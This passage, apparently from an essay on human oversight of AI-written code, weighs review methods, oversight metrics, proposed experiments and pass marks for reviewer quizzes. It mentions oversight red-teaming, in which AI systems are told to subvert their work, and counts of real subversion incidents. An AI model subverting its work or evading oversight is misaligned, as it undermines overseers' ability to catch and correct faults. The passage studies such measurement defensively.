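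*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) reports interviews with people who work in software. One interviewee proposed a compromise in which people don't need to understand every line, as long as they can use logs and diagrams to diagnose the system and reconstruct what it did when necessary. This is close to Lin and colleagues' reconstruction capacity, except that the interviewee would let people rely on tools.

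The disagreement is smaller than it looks for an online shop, because payment code would presumably count as critical under Anthropic's playbook and a person would review it. It is much larger for AI laboratories, where Bodkin and colleagues want people to understand the code that trains and tests new models. They object that Cherny's steps 3 and 4 don't check whether anyone does.

### Measuring oversight by its results

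Companies could also measure whether oversight works, regardless of what the people involved understand. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for AI companies that use AI to do their research. It defines oversight as both understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it, but distinguishes the ability to oversee from the oversight a company actually achieves, since a company with capable staff may decide that checking takes too long.

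The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight a company needs and how much it achieves. The gap can widen if AI writes more code or makes more mistakes than people do, and narrow if AI makes fewer mistakes or automated checks improve. Reviewers' understanding could therefore decline without oversight becoming less adequate, if the need for oversight declined faster.

Several of their metrics bear on code review:

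- **Oversight retrospectives** follow a random sample of AI-generated work, such as pull requests. The company records who or what reviewed each one, which defects turned up, how serious they were and when somebody found them.
- **Oversight red-teaming** measures how often a company's safeguards catch an AI system that researchers have told to subvert its work in a safe test environment.
- **Subversion incidents** are cases in which AI systems tried to subvert real work. The company records how many there were, how serious they were and how it detected them.
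- **Time allocation** shows how much of their time researchers spend reviewing AI output.

The retrospectives come closest to measuring whether reviewers catch accidental faults, but a company can count only the defects that someone eventually finds. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, and that companies may define a defect or a review differently. Selection can also skew the results, because if people review mainly the riskiest changes, those may have more defects than unreviewed ones even when review works well. A company could avoid this by choosing at random which changes get extra review.

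Bodkin and colleagues object that these metrics appear too late, and that nobody has said which value should make a company stop. An audit can halt a release before anything goes wrong. They also point out that red-teaming, as Chan and colleagues describe it, mainly tests automated safeguards rather than people. The metrics that laboratories already publish don't fill the gap either. For example, OpenAI reports how often people have to intervene in an agent's work, but a person may intervene because they understood the code or only because it crashed.

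These objections are reasonable, but audits need the same kind of evidence. If teams that pass let through as many serious faults as teams that fail, halting releases after a failed audit would achieve little.

### What would decide between them

A company that tried quizzes on randomly selected pull requests could extend the trial to compare other ways of approving changes. It would randomly assign each change to one of three groups. In the first, people would approve only the plan, and tests and AI reviewers would check the code. In the second, a person would also review the code as usual. In the third, that reviewer would have to answer questions about the change before approving it. Specialists who didn't know which group each change was in would later inspect a sample thoroughly and count the remaining faults.

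The faults that automated checks miss would matter most. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 faults, and tests and AI reviewers catch 90. Human reviewers who understand the code might catch half of all faults when working alone. If they also catch half of the remaining ten, they stop five more. But if people and machines tend to miss the same faults, they might stop only one. Stopping five would be a good reason to insist that reviewers understand the code, at least for payments, but stopping one might not justify their time.

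Such an experiment needs many code changes because serious faults are rare. If reviewers missed a serious fault in 2% of changes, and understanding the code halved this to 1%, a company would need about 2,300 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A large company could run an experiment of that size, but disasters are too rare for it to measure whether understanding prevents them.

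Researchers could test recovery from failures separately, since understanding might help people repair a system even if it doesn't help them find faults beforehand. In a drill, researchers could break a copy of the system, take away the AI tools, and measure how long teams took to find the cause. They would compare teams that had read the code with teams that had read only the plans. If Lin and colleagues are right, the difference should be large, especially for unusual failures. Repeating the drill with the tools available would show how much the difference matters in practice.

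If teams using plan approval and automated checks left as few serious faults as the group with questions, and recovered equally fast, it would be hard to justify making people understand every change. If people who understood the code kept catching faults that everything else missed, Cherny's steps would look unsafe for critical work. The answer may well differ between a shop's website and the software that trains an AI model, and it may change as AI reviewers improve.

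### How to justify a pass mark

Companies that want people to understand code still have to decide how much understanding is enough. Lin and colleagues give no number. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their capabilities and limits, but is vague about how good that understanding must be. In a survey reported in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, 23 of 50 respondents wanted help with review standards for AI-generated code.

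There is unlikely to be one right pass mark, because it should depend on the code as well as the person. An interviewee in the same work said that nobody may need to understand any line of a short-lived prototype, but that a database migration requires precise understanding of every statement.

The Angoff method, which is common in testing, uses experts' estimates to set a pass mark. The experts imagine a reviewer who is only just good enough and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. For a quiz of four questions, they might estimate 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. These add up to 3, so the pass mark is three out of four. The method is quick and makes the reasoning explicit, but it depends on the experts' idea of "good enough". They may disagree about that level, or may never have checked whether reviewers at that level catch faults.

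A total score can also hide a serious gap. A reviewer might get three questions right and miss the one about the timeout, which is the main thing to understand about `charge_once`. The company could require a correct answer to that question. Lin and colleagues' view that the three capacities can't compensate for one another similarly implies a separate pass mark for each. But each added requirement increases the chance that a competent reviewer fails through bad luck. If a competent reviewer has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent parts, they have a 73% chance of passing all three.

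A better justification would link scores to the cost of mistakes. Suppose 5% of changes to a shop's payment code contain a fault that would cost $10,000. A second reviewer costs $100 per change and catches half of the faults the first reviewer misses. If the first reviewer catches a share *d* of the faults, the second review saves an average of 0.05 × (1 − *d*) × 0.5 × $10,000 = $250 × (1 − *d*) per change. That is more than the $100 it costs if *d* is below 60%. The table applies this calculation to invented results for reviewers with different quiz scores.

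| Quiz score | Faults caught | Average saving from a second review |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 25% | $187.50 |
| 50% to 69% | 45% | $137.50 |
| 70% to 84% | 60% | $100 |
| 85% or more | 68% | $80 |

The company could set the pass mark at 70% and require a second review of changes approved by anyone who scored lower. A pass would then mean that a reviewer catches enough faults to work alone. For changes where a fault would cost only $500, a second review would never save more than $12.50, so the company wouldn't need a pass mark.

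The company would have to measure the middle column itself, using changes with known faults, because none of the experiments provides figures it could use. It would also have to repeat the measurements when it changed its AI tools. If a new coding agent put faults in only 2% of changes, a second review would save at most $100 even when the first reviewer caught nothing, and the company could drop the pass mark. If the remaining faults were subtler or more expensive, the company might have to raise the pass mark instead.
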